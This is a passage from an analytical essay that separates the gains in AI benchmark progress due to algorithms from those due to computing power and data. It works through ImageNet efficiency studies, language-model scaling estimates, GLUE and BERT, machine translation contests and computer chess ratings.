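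Fixed image features are like the expert's list of factors. If a procedure discards the colour of a photograph, no amount of training will let the classifier use colour. However, the simulation can't show how much useful information the features of 2012 discarded, because the researchers chose which factor to leave out. It also leaves out the possibility that faster computers could have helped engineers design better features.

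The penalty reduced the data the flexible model needed much more than it reduced the computation. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the flexibility that makes deep learning accurate also makes it use so much computing power.

Kernel methods were another alternative to deep networks, besides Gaussian mixtures and fixed features. They classify a new example by its similarity to the training examples, and can learn very complicated patterns without any layers. Support vector machines are the best-known kind. Thompson and colleagues note that Gaussian processes, another kind, can provably replace certain deep networks.

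The computation for kernel methods grows faster with the number of examples than it does for a network. Comparing every pair of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs would take about 720 billion comparisons. Researchers can avoid this by using approximations, so it doesn't rule kernel methods out. The evidence that Gaussian mixtures would have lagged at equal computing power therefore doesn't show that every method without learned layers would have fallen behind too.

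### Turning computing power into accuracy

Thompson and colleagues give a simple calculation of how much computing power deep learning needs to become more accurate. Modern networks usually have more weights than training examples, and the computation needed for training grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of examples. Statistical theory suggests that halving a typical prediction error takes at least four times as many examples. If the number of weights grows in proportion, training takes at least 16 times as much computation.

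That takes a lot of computing power, but it improves on a method whose performance levels off. Faster hardware and the newer method each make the other more valuable.

For the years after 2012, we can estimate the gains from both better methods and cheaper hardware. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* reports that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy with 44 times less computation. Moore's law would have made each operation about 11 times cheaper over the same period. Together, these gains would make the same result about 480 times cheaper. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for about three-fifths of the saving and cheaper hardware for the rest.

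The same calculation isn't possible for the jump of 2012. The calculation requires an old and a new method that reach the same accuracy, and no Fisher vector entry reached AlexNet's. The factor of 44 also applies only to image recognition at AlexNet's level of accuracy. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that a new translation design needed 61 times less computation to match one from only three years earlier, and that a Go program needed eight times less to match one from a year earlier.

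A method's benefit can also depend on the size of the network. In Karpathy's small network, switching to rectified linear units made no substantial difference on its own, yet AlexNet's designers say they could not have experimented with such large networks without them. Other inventions, such as connections that skip layers, become useful only in networks much larger than the one from 1989. A researcher who tested these methods with little computing power would have concluded that they helped very little.

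The comparison between transformers and convolutional networks shows a similar change. OpenAI's *Image GPT* describes transformers with 76 million to 1.4 billion weights, trained on images without labels. They became competitive with the best convolutional networks trained without labels, but needed significantly more computing power. The researchers concluded that computing power can replace knowledge that programmers build in by hand. Karpathy's tiny transformer, limited to the 1989 network's computing budget, did worse than the convolutional network. These results are only suggestive because the tasks differed, but they fit the idea that the best design depends on the computing budget.

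The available machines also influence which designs researchers try. LeCun wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that hardware and software tools had greatly influenced neural network research throughout its history. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even though other ideas may be better. On this view, neural networks did poorly for decades partly because ordinary processors suited them badly, and they succeeded around 2012 partly because chips designed for computer games happened to run them well.

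Speech recognition supports part of this argument. Computer clusters suited Gaussian mixtures, and GPUs then suited networks, whose main calculation is multiplying large tables of numbers. But the match with hardware does not explain why networks made fewer errors from the same recordings. Older methods could use GPUs too, and researchers had support vector machines running on them four years before AlexNet. Hardware probably explains when the jump happened better than why deep networks made it. It is harder to judge what other methods would have achieved with as much specialised hardware and engineering.

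Not every notable advance needed the new chips. OpenAI estimates that DQN, a deep learning program that learned to play Atari games, took 2.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations to train, about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's total. The ordinary processor that would have needed 385 days to train AlexNet could have trained DQN in about two days. A processor from ten years earlier, 32 times slower by Moore's law, would have taken about two months. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to run the games, but it suggests that researchers could have trained such a program years earlier if they had known how.

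## Statistical decompositions of progress

Karpathy rebuilt a single old network and tested better methods on it. Other researchers have collected results from dozens or hundreds of systems and estimated how much of the improvement came from better algorithms, how much from training compute and how much from data. The main estimates for image recognition start with AlexNet, so they describe progress after the 2012 jump better than the jump itself.

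### Matching AlexNet with less computation

One method is to fix a target accuracy and track how much computation networks need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for ImageNet in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the source of OpenAI's figure of a 44-fold saving in computation between 2012 and 2019. They trained AlexNet, which reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, then trained later networks on the same photographs and counted how many passes through the training set each one needed to match that score. Multiplying the passes by the number of photographs and the operations per photograph gives the total computation.

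| Network | Passes, compared with AlexNet | Operations per pass | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 times fewer | 2.6 times more | 4.3 times fewer |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 times fewer | 1.35 times fewer | 11 times fewer |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 times fewer | 5.5 times fewer | 21 times fewer |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 times fewer | 5.5 times fewer | 25 times fewer |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 times fewer | 2.0 times fewer | 44 times fewer |

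A factor of 44 is about five and a half halvings, or one every 16 months.

This method can detect advances that barely show in a list of records. Batch normalisation lowered the best error rate on ImageNet only slightly, but Hernandez and Brown note that it cut the computation needed to match the accuracy of an earlier network, Inception, by a factor of 14. This supports Greenblatt's view that batch normalisation was more important than its effect on the benchmark record would suggest.

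The factor of 44 depends on some details of training. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the measured saving to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also reduced the size of the weight adjustments more smoothly when training the later networks. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four but hardly changed the final accuracy.

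### How the target changes the answer

The measured gain in efficiency also depends on the accuracy target. Suppose an old network needs 100 units of computation to reach 70% accuracy and 1,000 to reach 75%, but never reaches 80%. A new network needs 10 units for 70%, 20 for 75% and 40 for 80%. The new network is then 10 times as efficient at 70% and 50 times as efficient at 75%, but the ratio has no finite value at 80%.

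In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) raised this objection and calculated halving times for five targets. They used top-1 accuracy, which counts only a program's first guess.

| Target top-1 accuracy | Time for the required computation to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The longest halving time is more than ten times the shortest, but nearly all of that difference comes from the 88% target. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time changes by a factor of less than 1.5. Hernandez and Brown's estimate was similarly stable when they repeated their calculation for the accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015, and got a halving time of 17 months instead of 16.

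The choice of target therefore matters most near the limit of what systems can do. In 2012, AlexNet's accuracy was a target near that limit, because no older method had come close to it in the contest.

### An equation for accuracy

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one equation to 124 computer vision models tested on ImageNet, so they did not have to choose a target. They took at most three models from each paper and used the original designers' published results. They excluded later re-implementations, which might have benefited from newer software, and networks designed by automated search.

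The equation combines effective compute (C), which measures how much computing power a system has and how well it uses it, with effective data (D), which does the same for training photographs. P is top-1 accuracy:

σ<sup>−1</sup>(P) = σ<sup>−1</sup>(σ(C) × σ(D)) + ε

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and σ<sup>−1</sup> reverses it. The last term, ε, is random error. Without it, accuracy is simply σ(C) × σ(D). With the fitted values filled in, the two ingredients are:

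C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

Compute and data are measured as multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations and 1.28 million photographs. For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero, so C = 0.889 and D = 1.783. The predicted accuracy is σ(C) × σ(D) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%. AlexNet's actual top-1 accuracy was about 63%.

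Ten times as much computing power adds 0.355 to C and raises the prediction to 66.5%. Each year of learning to use computing power better adds 0.159 to C, so about 2.2 years would have the same effect.

Because the equation multiplies the two parts, a shortage of data limits how much computing power can improve accuracy. However large C becomes, the predicted accuracy can't exceed σ(D), which is 85.6% for the methods of 2012 with AlexNet's training set.

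The halving time can be calculated from two of the fitted values. Doubling the computing power adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, to C. A year of better methods adds 0.159, so better methods take 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 years, or 8.1 months, to match a doubling. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the equation to 100 random resamples of their data. The average halving time across these fits was 8.95 months, which they round to nine, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 25 months.

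At the lower end of this wide interval, better methods would save computation about six times as fast as Moore's law makes it cheaper, and at the upper end, slightly more slowly. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months is well within the interval, but Erdil and Besiroglu think it is too long, partly because AlexNet's accuracy is a low target for later networks.

The value of 0.019 in the data equation was too small to distinguish from zero. Newer methods clearly made better use of computing power, but these results can't show whether the methods also learned more from each photograph.

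### Dividing the credit between algorithms and computing power

When two changes help each other, the credit each one gets depends on which comes first. In the earlier example, the old method has an error rate of 30% on one computer and 29% on a hundred, while the new method has 35% on one and 15% on a hundred. Adding the computers first cuts the error rate by one percentage point, and switching methods then cuts it by 14. Switching methods first raises the error rate by five points, and adding the computers then cuts it by 20.

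Shapley values, a technique from game theory, average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. In the example, the new method gets credit for 4.5 points and the computers for 10.5, for a total of 15. This rule is fair, but a single share doesn't show how much the new method's value depends on the number of computers.

The three factors (algorithms, computing power and data) can be ordered in six ways. Erdil and Besiroglu used their equation to predict the accuracy at each step of every ordering, then averaged the results. BiT-L and the two ViT networks in the table are later systems trained on much larger collections of photographs.

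| Comparison | Algorithms | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | – |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Algorithms account for about two-thirds of the improvement up to ResNet-50, but only a quarter to a third of the improvement from the ResNet family to the later networks. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and computing power were about equally important overall, but that algorithms mattered more in the early years.

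"Algorithms" here means any improvement over time that computing power and data don't explain. It includes new designs, small refinements in training, and anything else that made networks more accurate at the same scale.

### Why these estimates leave out the jump

Both studies of image recognition measure progress from AlexNet onwards. Hernandez and Brown compared only neural networks, none older than AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu probably did the same with their 124 models, since they estimated computing power from each model's architecture and the number of passes through the training set. Comparing AlexNet with ResNet-50 can't show how much better AlexNet was than Fisher vectors.

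Erdil and Besiroglu's equation could not reveal a jump even if they added older systems to the data, because it has algorithms improving at the same pace every year. Applied to 2011, with AlexNet's computing power and photographs, it gives an accuracy of 57.6%, three points below its figure for 2012. The difference is small because of the assumption of steady progress, not because of any 2011 result. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that they had too few models, most of them from later years, to tell whether the pace was constant.

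Hernandez and Brown believe that AlexNet greatly reduced the computation needed to reach its level of accuracy, but they did not try to measure the saving. They suggest that the first system to do something new may represent a 100-fold or greater gain in efficiency. For example, they guess that scaling up DQN, the Atari program, to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo did. These are informal guesses, but they show why the 44-fold saving may greatly understate algorithmic progress in the period.

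### Chess, weather and other problems

Studies of other problems use longer records, some going back decades before deep learning. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked at logic puzzles, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. Where she could compare the two, gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, or a third to a half of the total. Most improvements were incremental and fairly smooth over periods of a few years.

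Grace treats these estimates as optimistic because people are more likely to keep records of problems where progress is fast. The methods also vary. For chess and Go, she estimated how much a doubling of computing power improves a program, and credited the remaining progress to software.

Her survey includes records in speech and image recognition up to about 2012 but does not divide that progress between algorithms and hardware. She cites the speech researcher Roger Moore, who wrote in 2012 that error rates for conversational speech seemed to be levelling off between 20% and 50%. Five years later, Microsoft's program reached 5.1% on Switchboard. AI Impacts later added a note to its summary of the survey that machine learning had progressed faster since 2013.

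Grace also quotes a 2013 email in which LeCun explained AlexNet's win. He called the method his "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks, and attributed its success to very efficient GPU code. The code let the team train a network in about a week, and they spent eight months trying different settings. On his account, the extra computing power also helped the team search for a good design, a contribution these statistical studies don't count.

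*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes much more of the progress to computing power. Thompson, Ge and Manso plotted the performance of systems in five fields against the logarithm of the computing power used, and measured how much of the variation in performance a straight line accounts for.

| Field | Data points | Effect of ten times more computing power | Variation explained |
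|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Weather forecasts, three to seven days ahead | 18–22 | Error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The protein result depends on only five systems. The oil result comes from a single company, and Thompson and colleagues obtained it after removing a downward trend caused by the easy sites running out.

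A more general problem is that the share of variation a factor explains can differ from the share of progress it caused. A chess program might gain 50 rating points every year, 25 from better software and 25 from faster computers, while its computing power doubles every two years. Its rating would lie exactly on a straight line against the logarithm of computing power, so the method would attribute 100% of the variation to computing power, although faster computers produced only half the gain.

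Thompson and colleagues have separate evidence that computing power improves performance. Weather forecasters, for example, run the same calculation for longer to see how much the forecast improves. But they acknowledge that their percentages implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use the additional power.

Estimates of hardware's share of progress in chess depend heavily on the method. Grace attributed about half of the progress to hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2022 analysis by Tom Adamczewski that found hardware about twice as important as software, or about two-thirds of the total. Thompson and colleagues put hardware's share at 88%. The estimates cover different periods and programs, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how each method treats improvements that arrived together.

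Running old programs on new computers, and new programs on old ones, is a more direct test. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment with programs that solve logic puzzles. Programs from 2019 on computers from 1999 solved about as many puzzles as programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The equivalent for image recognition in 2012 would be to run AlexNet's design on an older computer and Fisher vectors with much more computing power.

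### Language models

Ho and colleagues applied Erdil and Besiroglu's approach to 231 language models. They started from a known relationship between a model's size, the amount of training text and how well the model predicts the next word:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, which is lower when predictions are better. N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and text. Ho and colleagues represented better algorithms by making the effective values of N and D grow by a constant percentage every year, even if the actual values stay the same.

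They tried around 90 versions of the equation. Their preferred version implies that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. But growth in computing power contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did.

The estimated saving may be too large. Newer models usually have both better algorithms and more computing power, so a statistical analysis can easily credit one with the effect of the other. Whitfill (2025) argues that correcting for this kind of bias could reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

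The equation also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions without that assumption, and these predicted the results almost as well. They could not clearly determine from their data whether the assumption was true.

### Savings that grow with the scale of training

Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption by training their own networks. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the previous standard for processing text. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read.

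On small networks, most of the individual improvements they tested cut the required computation by less than half. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs, cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for improvements they did not test brought the total to about 76. They calculate that Ho and colleagues' results imply a saving of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

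Most of the missing factor seems to come from savings that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast each network's loss falls with training compute, after subtracting the part that no network can remove. The loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. The ratio of the two powers is 0.72, so when an LSTM's training compute grows tenfold, a transformer needs only 10<sup>0.72</sup>, or 5.2, times as much compute as before to match its loss. The transformer's advantage therefore almost doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

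Their measurements fit this calculation. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2017 computing budgets gives a saving of about 77 times.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 budgets, better algorithms reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of this saving came from the switch to transformers and 16% from a new rule for dividing a budget between a larger network and more training text. Both savings depend on scale. At a budget of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the algorithms of the whole period might have saved only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold saving that Moore's law would give in ten years.

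The 2023 figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose networks had fewer than 30 million weights. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two powers by 25% in either direction, the total saving ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and another way of making the same change gave an even wider range. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better if researchers tuned them as much as they have tuned transformers. The increase from 7.9 to 29 is much better supported because it does not depend on extrapolation.

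The apparent speed of algorithmic progress also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers with one recent improvement that always halves the compute needed. The saving over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, which implies no further progress, while the saving over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even though the algorithm stays the same.

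### What this means for crediting the jump

If an algorithm's advantage depends on scale, so does its share of a jump in performance. The share estimated for AlexNet's design when trained on GPUs would not hold for training on one ordinary processor, where the same design might only have matched Fisher vectors.

The figure may not be finite at AlexNet's accuracy, because Fisher vectors might never have reached that accuracy with any amount of computing power. The statistical studies don't include the results needed to find out.

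An algorithm can also cause a jump years after its invention. A statistical model that measures algorithmic progress by the calendar would count the advantage of convolutional networks on large photographs as progress made in 2012, even though the basic design dates from the late 1980s. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that, similarly, much of the apparent yearly progress in language model algorithms may come from steadily growing computing budgets.

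*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the dependence on scale with a formula. The usual assumption is that capability equals algorithm quality (A) multiplied by training compute (T). An extreme alternative multiplies T by whichever of A and T is smaller. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and doubling A changes nothing. If T rises to 100, capability rises to 10,000, a hundred times as much from ten times the computing power. Someone tracking only computing power would see a sudden acceleration, and looking only at new algorithms would not reveal its cause.

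The paper also suggests that the influence may run in the other direction, with researchers developing algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected computing budgets to keep growing. AlexNet's history partly fits this explanation, since its designers divided the network between two GPUs and chose units that made large networks faster to train. With only ordinary processors, they might have worked on different improvements, perhaps ones that helped more at small scale. In that case, comparing AlexNet's actual design on fast and slow computers would overstate how much deep learning needed GPUs.

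## Language, translation and board games

In 2017, Constantin judged that chess, Go and three tests of written language were on their old trends, and called translation unclear. Computing budgets have grown enormously since then. If deep learning's advantage grows with scale, some of the fields where she saw no jump should have had one by now.

### Constantin's three language tests

Constantin took her language scores from a wiki kept by the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body.

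The first test consists of 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A typical question gives a pair such as "kitten : cat" and five other pairs, and the right answer is the pair with the same relation, such as "calf : cow". The programs' scores had risen roughly in a straight line to about the average college applicant's score of 57%. None of the programs used deep learning, so their scores could not show a deep learning jump.

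In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, on the same questions. It got 53.7% right with no worked examples, 59.1% with one and 65.2% with several. Training took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, more than 600,000 times AlexNet's total. Smaller versions did worse. Some of the questions may have been in the web pages GPT-3 trained on.

The second test gives a program a question and a list of sentences, and the program has to rank those that answer the question above the others. Constantin saw a jump around 2006, before anyone used deep learning for the task, and steady progress after that. The best score was 0.709 in 2013, and the first neural network, in 2014, reached 0.711. Late in 2019 a team at Amazon reported 0.943 on a slightly cleaned version of the test. Their network had first trained on a lot of ordinary text, then on a separate collection of questions.

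Measured as the distance from a perfect score of 1, the error halved about once every seven years between 2010 and 2013, and about once every two years between 2014 and 2019. Progress became about three times as fast, but only after several years in which neural networks had made little difference.

In the third test, a program decides whether two sentences from news stories mean the same thing. The F1 score is high only if the program finds most of the true paraphrases and wrongly labels few other pairs as paraphrases. The record rose from 81.3% in 2006 to 85.9% in 2013, or about 0.66 points a year. The 2013 method used matrix factorisation, which compresses a large table of word counts into a smaller one. It did not use deep learning, and it was still the best when OpenAI compared systems in June 2018.

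In October 2018 Google's network BERT reached 89.3%. That gain of 3.4 points equalled 5.2 years of progress at the earlier rate, but the previous record had stood for about five years. By AI Impacts' formula, BERT was therefore hardly early, and it brought the record back to the old trend line.

In July 2019 RoBERTa, a network of the same design, reached 92.3%. The record had risen three points in nine months, a gain that would have taken four and a half years at the old rate.

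Constantin was therefore right that the language series showed no deep learning jump by 2017. But the series were weak evidence about what it could do, because they included so little deep learning.

### GLUE and BERT

GLUE, a benchmark that researchers at New York University and other institutions released in April 2018, combines nine language tests. Besides the paraphrase test, they include judging whether a film review is positive and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The overall score is an average across the tests.

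Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google designed BERT and compared it with earlier systems on eight of the nine tasks. The main rival was GPT, the first network in the OpenAI series that led to GPT-3.

| System | Weights (millions) | Average score | Paraphrase test (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with pre-trained word features (ELMo) | – | 71.0 | 84.9% |
| Best earlier system for each task | – | 74.0 | 86.0% |
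| GPT, June 2018 | 117 | 75.1 | 82.3% |
| BERT, smaller version | 110 | 79.6 | 88.9% |
| BERT, larger version | 340 | 82.1 | 89.3% |

GPT scored only about a point higher than a collection of older systems, each of which engineers had tuned for one task, while BERT scored eight points higher than that collection. As in speech recognition, the gain depends on the baseline, and BERT's lead over the single LSTM system was 11 points.

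The overall score across all nine tasks rose from 72.8 for GPT to 80.5 for BERT and 88.5 for RoBERTa, compared with 87.1 for people. If error is measured as the distance from 100, BERT removed 28% of GPT's error, and RoBERTa removed 41% of what was left. AlexNet had removed 36% of the remaining error on ImageNet.

These proportions are similar, but nobody can calculate a years-equivalent for GLUE, because the benchmark was only six months old when BERT arrived. GLUE also averages different kinds of scores, so an error of 20 does not mean one wrong answer in five. The older paraphrase and question-answering records show a change in the rate of progress more clearly than a single jump. ELMo, GPT, BERT and RoBERTa arrived within about 18 months, and each had a higher overall score than the one before.

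GLUE soon became too easy, so its designers released a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, in 2019. Google's T5 scored 88.9 on it that October, against 89.8 for people.

### How much came from text and computing power?

All four networks were pre-trained on large amounts of ordinary text. BERT's main task was to predict missing words. In "She poured the ___ into a cup", a network trained on enough text will assign "tea" a higher probability than "gravel". Nobody has to label the text, because the original sentence supplies the answer.

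OpenAI measured the effect of pre-training by training GPT's design without it. The average score across a set of tasks fell by 14.8 points, from 74.7 to 59.9. Keeping the pre-training but replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the score by 5.6 points. Both figures come from one size of network and one collection of text, but they suggest that pre-training mattered more than the choice of a transformer over an LSTM.

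GPT predicts each word from the words before it, while BERT uses the words on both sides. To measure the effect of this difference, Devlin and colleagues at Google trained a network the size of the smaller BERT on the same text, but let it look only at the preceding words. Its accuracy on the paraphrase test's validation examples was 77.5%, compared with 86.7% for BERT. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, it got 82.1%, compared with 84.4%. Text and network size were the same, so BERT's design improved accuracy by about nine points on the first task and two on the second.

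GPT and the smaller version of BERT differed in both design and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of design. The networks were about the same size, but BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia articles, and GPT on about 800 million words of books.

RoBERTa showed that BERT's design could do better with more training. On the sentence-inference task, the larger BERT had an accuracy of 86.6%. Researchers at Facebook trained essentially the same network on similar text for at least three times as long, with better settings, and reached 89.0%. They then used ten times as much text and trained for even longer, which raised accuracy to 90.2%. About two-thirds of the total improvement required more computing power but no extra text.

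BERT took roughly 10<sup>20</sup> operations to train, a few hundred times AlexNet's total. Google used 64 of its specialised chips for four days. RoBERTa's first version trained on 1,024 GPUs for about a day. The gains of 2018 and 2019 therefore depended on a lot of computing power, but computing power alone would not have been enough. Without pre-training, GPT's design had only the small labelled datasets to learn from, and more passes through them would soon have stopped helping.

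As with pre-trained image networks, the gains came from both data and algorithms. The text had been available for years before researchers had a method and enough computing power to learn from it.

### Why Constantin's translation scores could not settle the question

Translation contests usually report BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a program's translation shares with a human one. It averages the matches for sequences of one, two, three and four words, and penalises translations that are too short.

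A BLEU score depends heavily on the human translation the program's output is compared with. Suppose the human translation is "She left the house early", and the program writes "She left home early". Three of the program's four words match, but only one of its three word pairs does. If the organisers add a second human translation that says "She left home early", the program's output matches it perfectly. A test with four human translations for each sentence therefore gives higher scores than a test with one.

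Constantin compared scores from different years, languages and contests. In OpenMT, a contest run by NIST, the top score for Arabic to English fell from 0.48 in 2008 to about 0.40 in 2012, while the top score for Chinese to English rose from 0.30 to about 0.32. It is much more likely that the Arabic score fell because the test texts changed than because translation got worse. If a change of texts can lower scores by eight points (0.08), these scores cannot show whether a new method brought a gain of three.

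She then compared these results with those of Google's 2016 neural system, which scored 0.404 from English to French and 0.263 from English to German. Google's scores came from WMT, another contest with other languages, so it is more useful to compare them with the scores of phrase-based systems on the same sentences. Phrase-based translation, the standard method at the time, looks up short phrases in a large table of known translations and uses a language model to choose a fluent combination. In Google's paper, phrase-based systems scored 0.370 for French and 0.207 for German, so the neural system led by 3.4 and 5.6 points on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

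Constantin also reported that human judges rated Google's neural translations "60-87% better". These percentages are the share of the gap between phrase-based and human translation that the neural system closed. From Chinese to English, judges gave the phrase-based system an average of 3.69 out of 6, the neural system 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the neural system closed 0.57 points of a 0.95-point gap, or 60%. Google chose the sentences and ran the ratings itself, so the contests are better evidence.

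### The 2015 and 2016 translation contests

The University of Edinburgh entered WMT every year with several kinds of translation system. Rico Sennrich and Barry Haddow later compared how they translated one fixed set of sentences from English to German. Syntax-based systems are like phrase-based ones but also use the grammatical structure of the sentence.

| Year | Phrase-based | Syntax-based | Neural |
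|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | – |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | – |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 (University of Montreal) |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 |

In 2015 a basic neural network was three points behind the best older method, but a year later a neural system was 2.6 points ahead. The record had risen by 0.85 points a year from 2013 to 2015, then rose by 2.7 in 2016. This put it 2.2 years ahead of its earlier trend, close to AlexNet's 2.9 years on the raw scale. The older methods alone had improved by 0.6 points a year, so the neural system was 4.3 years ahead of them.

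Human judges saw a similar change. For English to German in 2015, they ranked Montreal's full entry, which combined several networks, level with Edinburgh's syntax-based system. In 2016 they ranked Edinburgh's neural system first on its own. WMT (2016) also ranked Edinburgh's neural system first for Czech to English, with a phrase-based system from Johns Hopkins University second. The organisers collected 542,000 comparisons between translations that year, and repeatedly resampled them to give systems different ranks only if the difference was reliable.

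*Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reports that Edinburgh's neural systems were best or tied for best in seven of eight language directions, among entries that used only the contest's own training data. It also reports gains of 4.3 to 11.2 BLEU points, but these are over Edinburgh's own baseline systems and do not measure the lead over phrase-based translation.

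Much of the gain came from a new way of using text. Edinburgh's team translated ordinary German news articles into English by machine and used the resulting pairs as extra training examples. This raised a single network's score on the 2016 English-to-German test from 26.8 to 31.6. Combining several networks and reranking their output raised the score to 34.2. Without the news articles, the network might not have beaten the older methods.

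The technique let the neural system learn from such articles, which phrase-based systems already used to train their language models. It therefore gave the neural system no unfair advantage in data.

Computing power was less of an obstacle in translation than in language modelling. University groups typically trained translation networks on one graphics chip in a week or two, similar to what AlexNet needed. Google's larger English-to-French system took about 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, some 300 times as many as AlexNet. In 2017 a transformer, then a new design and not based on a model of the brain, scored 28.4 for English-to-German translation. It beat Google's combined networks by two points with about an eighth of the computation.

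### Chess

Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays programs against each other and publishes Elo ratings. The difference between two programs' ratings gives their expected scores. A program rated 100 points above its opponent should score 64%, counting a draw as half a win.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more in the best SSDF rating between 1984 and 2018. In the list it used, the top rating rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 2,935 in 2007, an average of 57 points a year, and then to 3,238 in 2008. The 303-point gain in 2008 equalled 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate, so that rating came about four years early.

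This is the largest jump in the series, and deep learning had no part in it. The winning program, Rybka, searched through possible moves and judged positions with rules its author had written. SSDF also moved some programs to a faster computer that year, and the average program gained 120 points. Grace, whose analysis AI Impacts quotes, noted that two other rating lists showed large jumps at the same time without a hardware change. If faster hardware accounts for 120 of the 303 points, the software was about two years early.

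The first deep learning chess program that Constantin cited was Giraffe, from 2015. It was rated 2,412, about the level of the best programs of the late 1990s. She suggested that such programs might improve with tuning, and they did. In December 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, beat the leading program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That is a score of 64%, equivalent to a lead of 100 rating points.

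AlphaZero and Stockfish had unequal computing power in the comparison. AlphaZero ran on four specialised Google chips, and Stockfish ran on ordinary processors. DeepMind had also used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's training games.

Stockfish provides a better test. Until 2020 it judged positions with a formula that people had written and tuned, which added up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. In August 2020 its developers kept the search but added a small neural network that scores positions. The network runs on an ordinary processor and saves work by updating only the calculations that the last move affects.

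The change added about 80 to 100 rating points on the same hardware, even though the program now examined fewer positions per second. At the average rate of 57 points a year, a gain of 90 points takes about a year and a half. Most of the developers' changes add only a few points, so this was an exceptional improvement, though smaller than Rybka's in 2008.

The gain is an algorithmic improvement in play, because both versions had the same processor and time limit. It did need extra computing power beforehand, because developers trained the network on many positions that the old Stockfish had searched and scored.

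Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) extends the series to 2023. Ratings near the top also understate improvement because the best programs draw most of their games against each other, even when one is stronger.

### AlphaGo and its hardware

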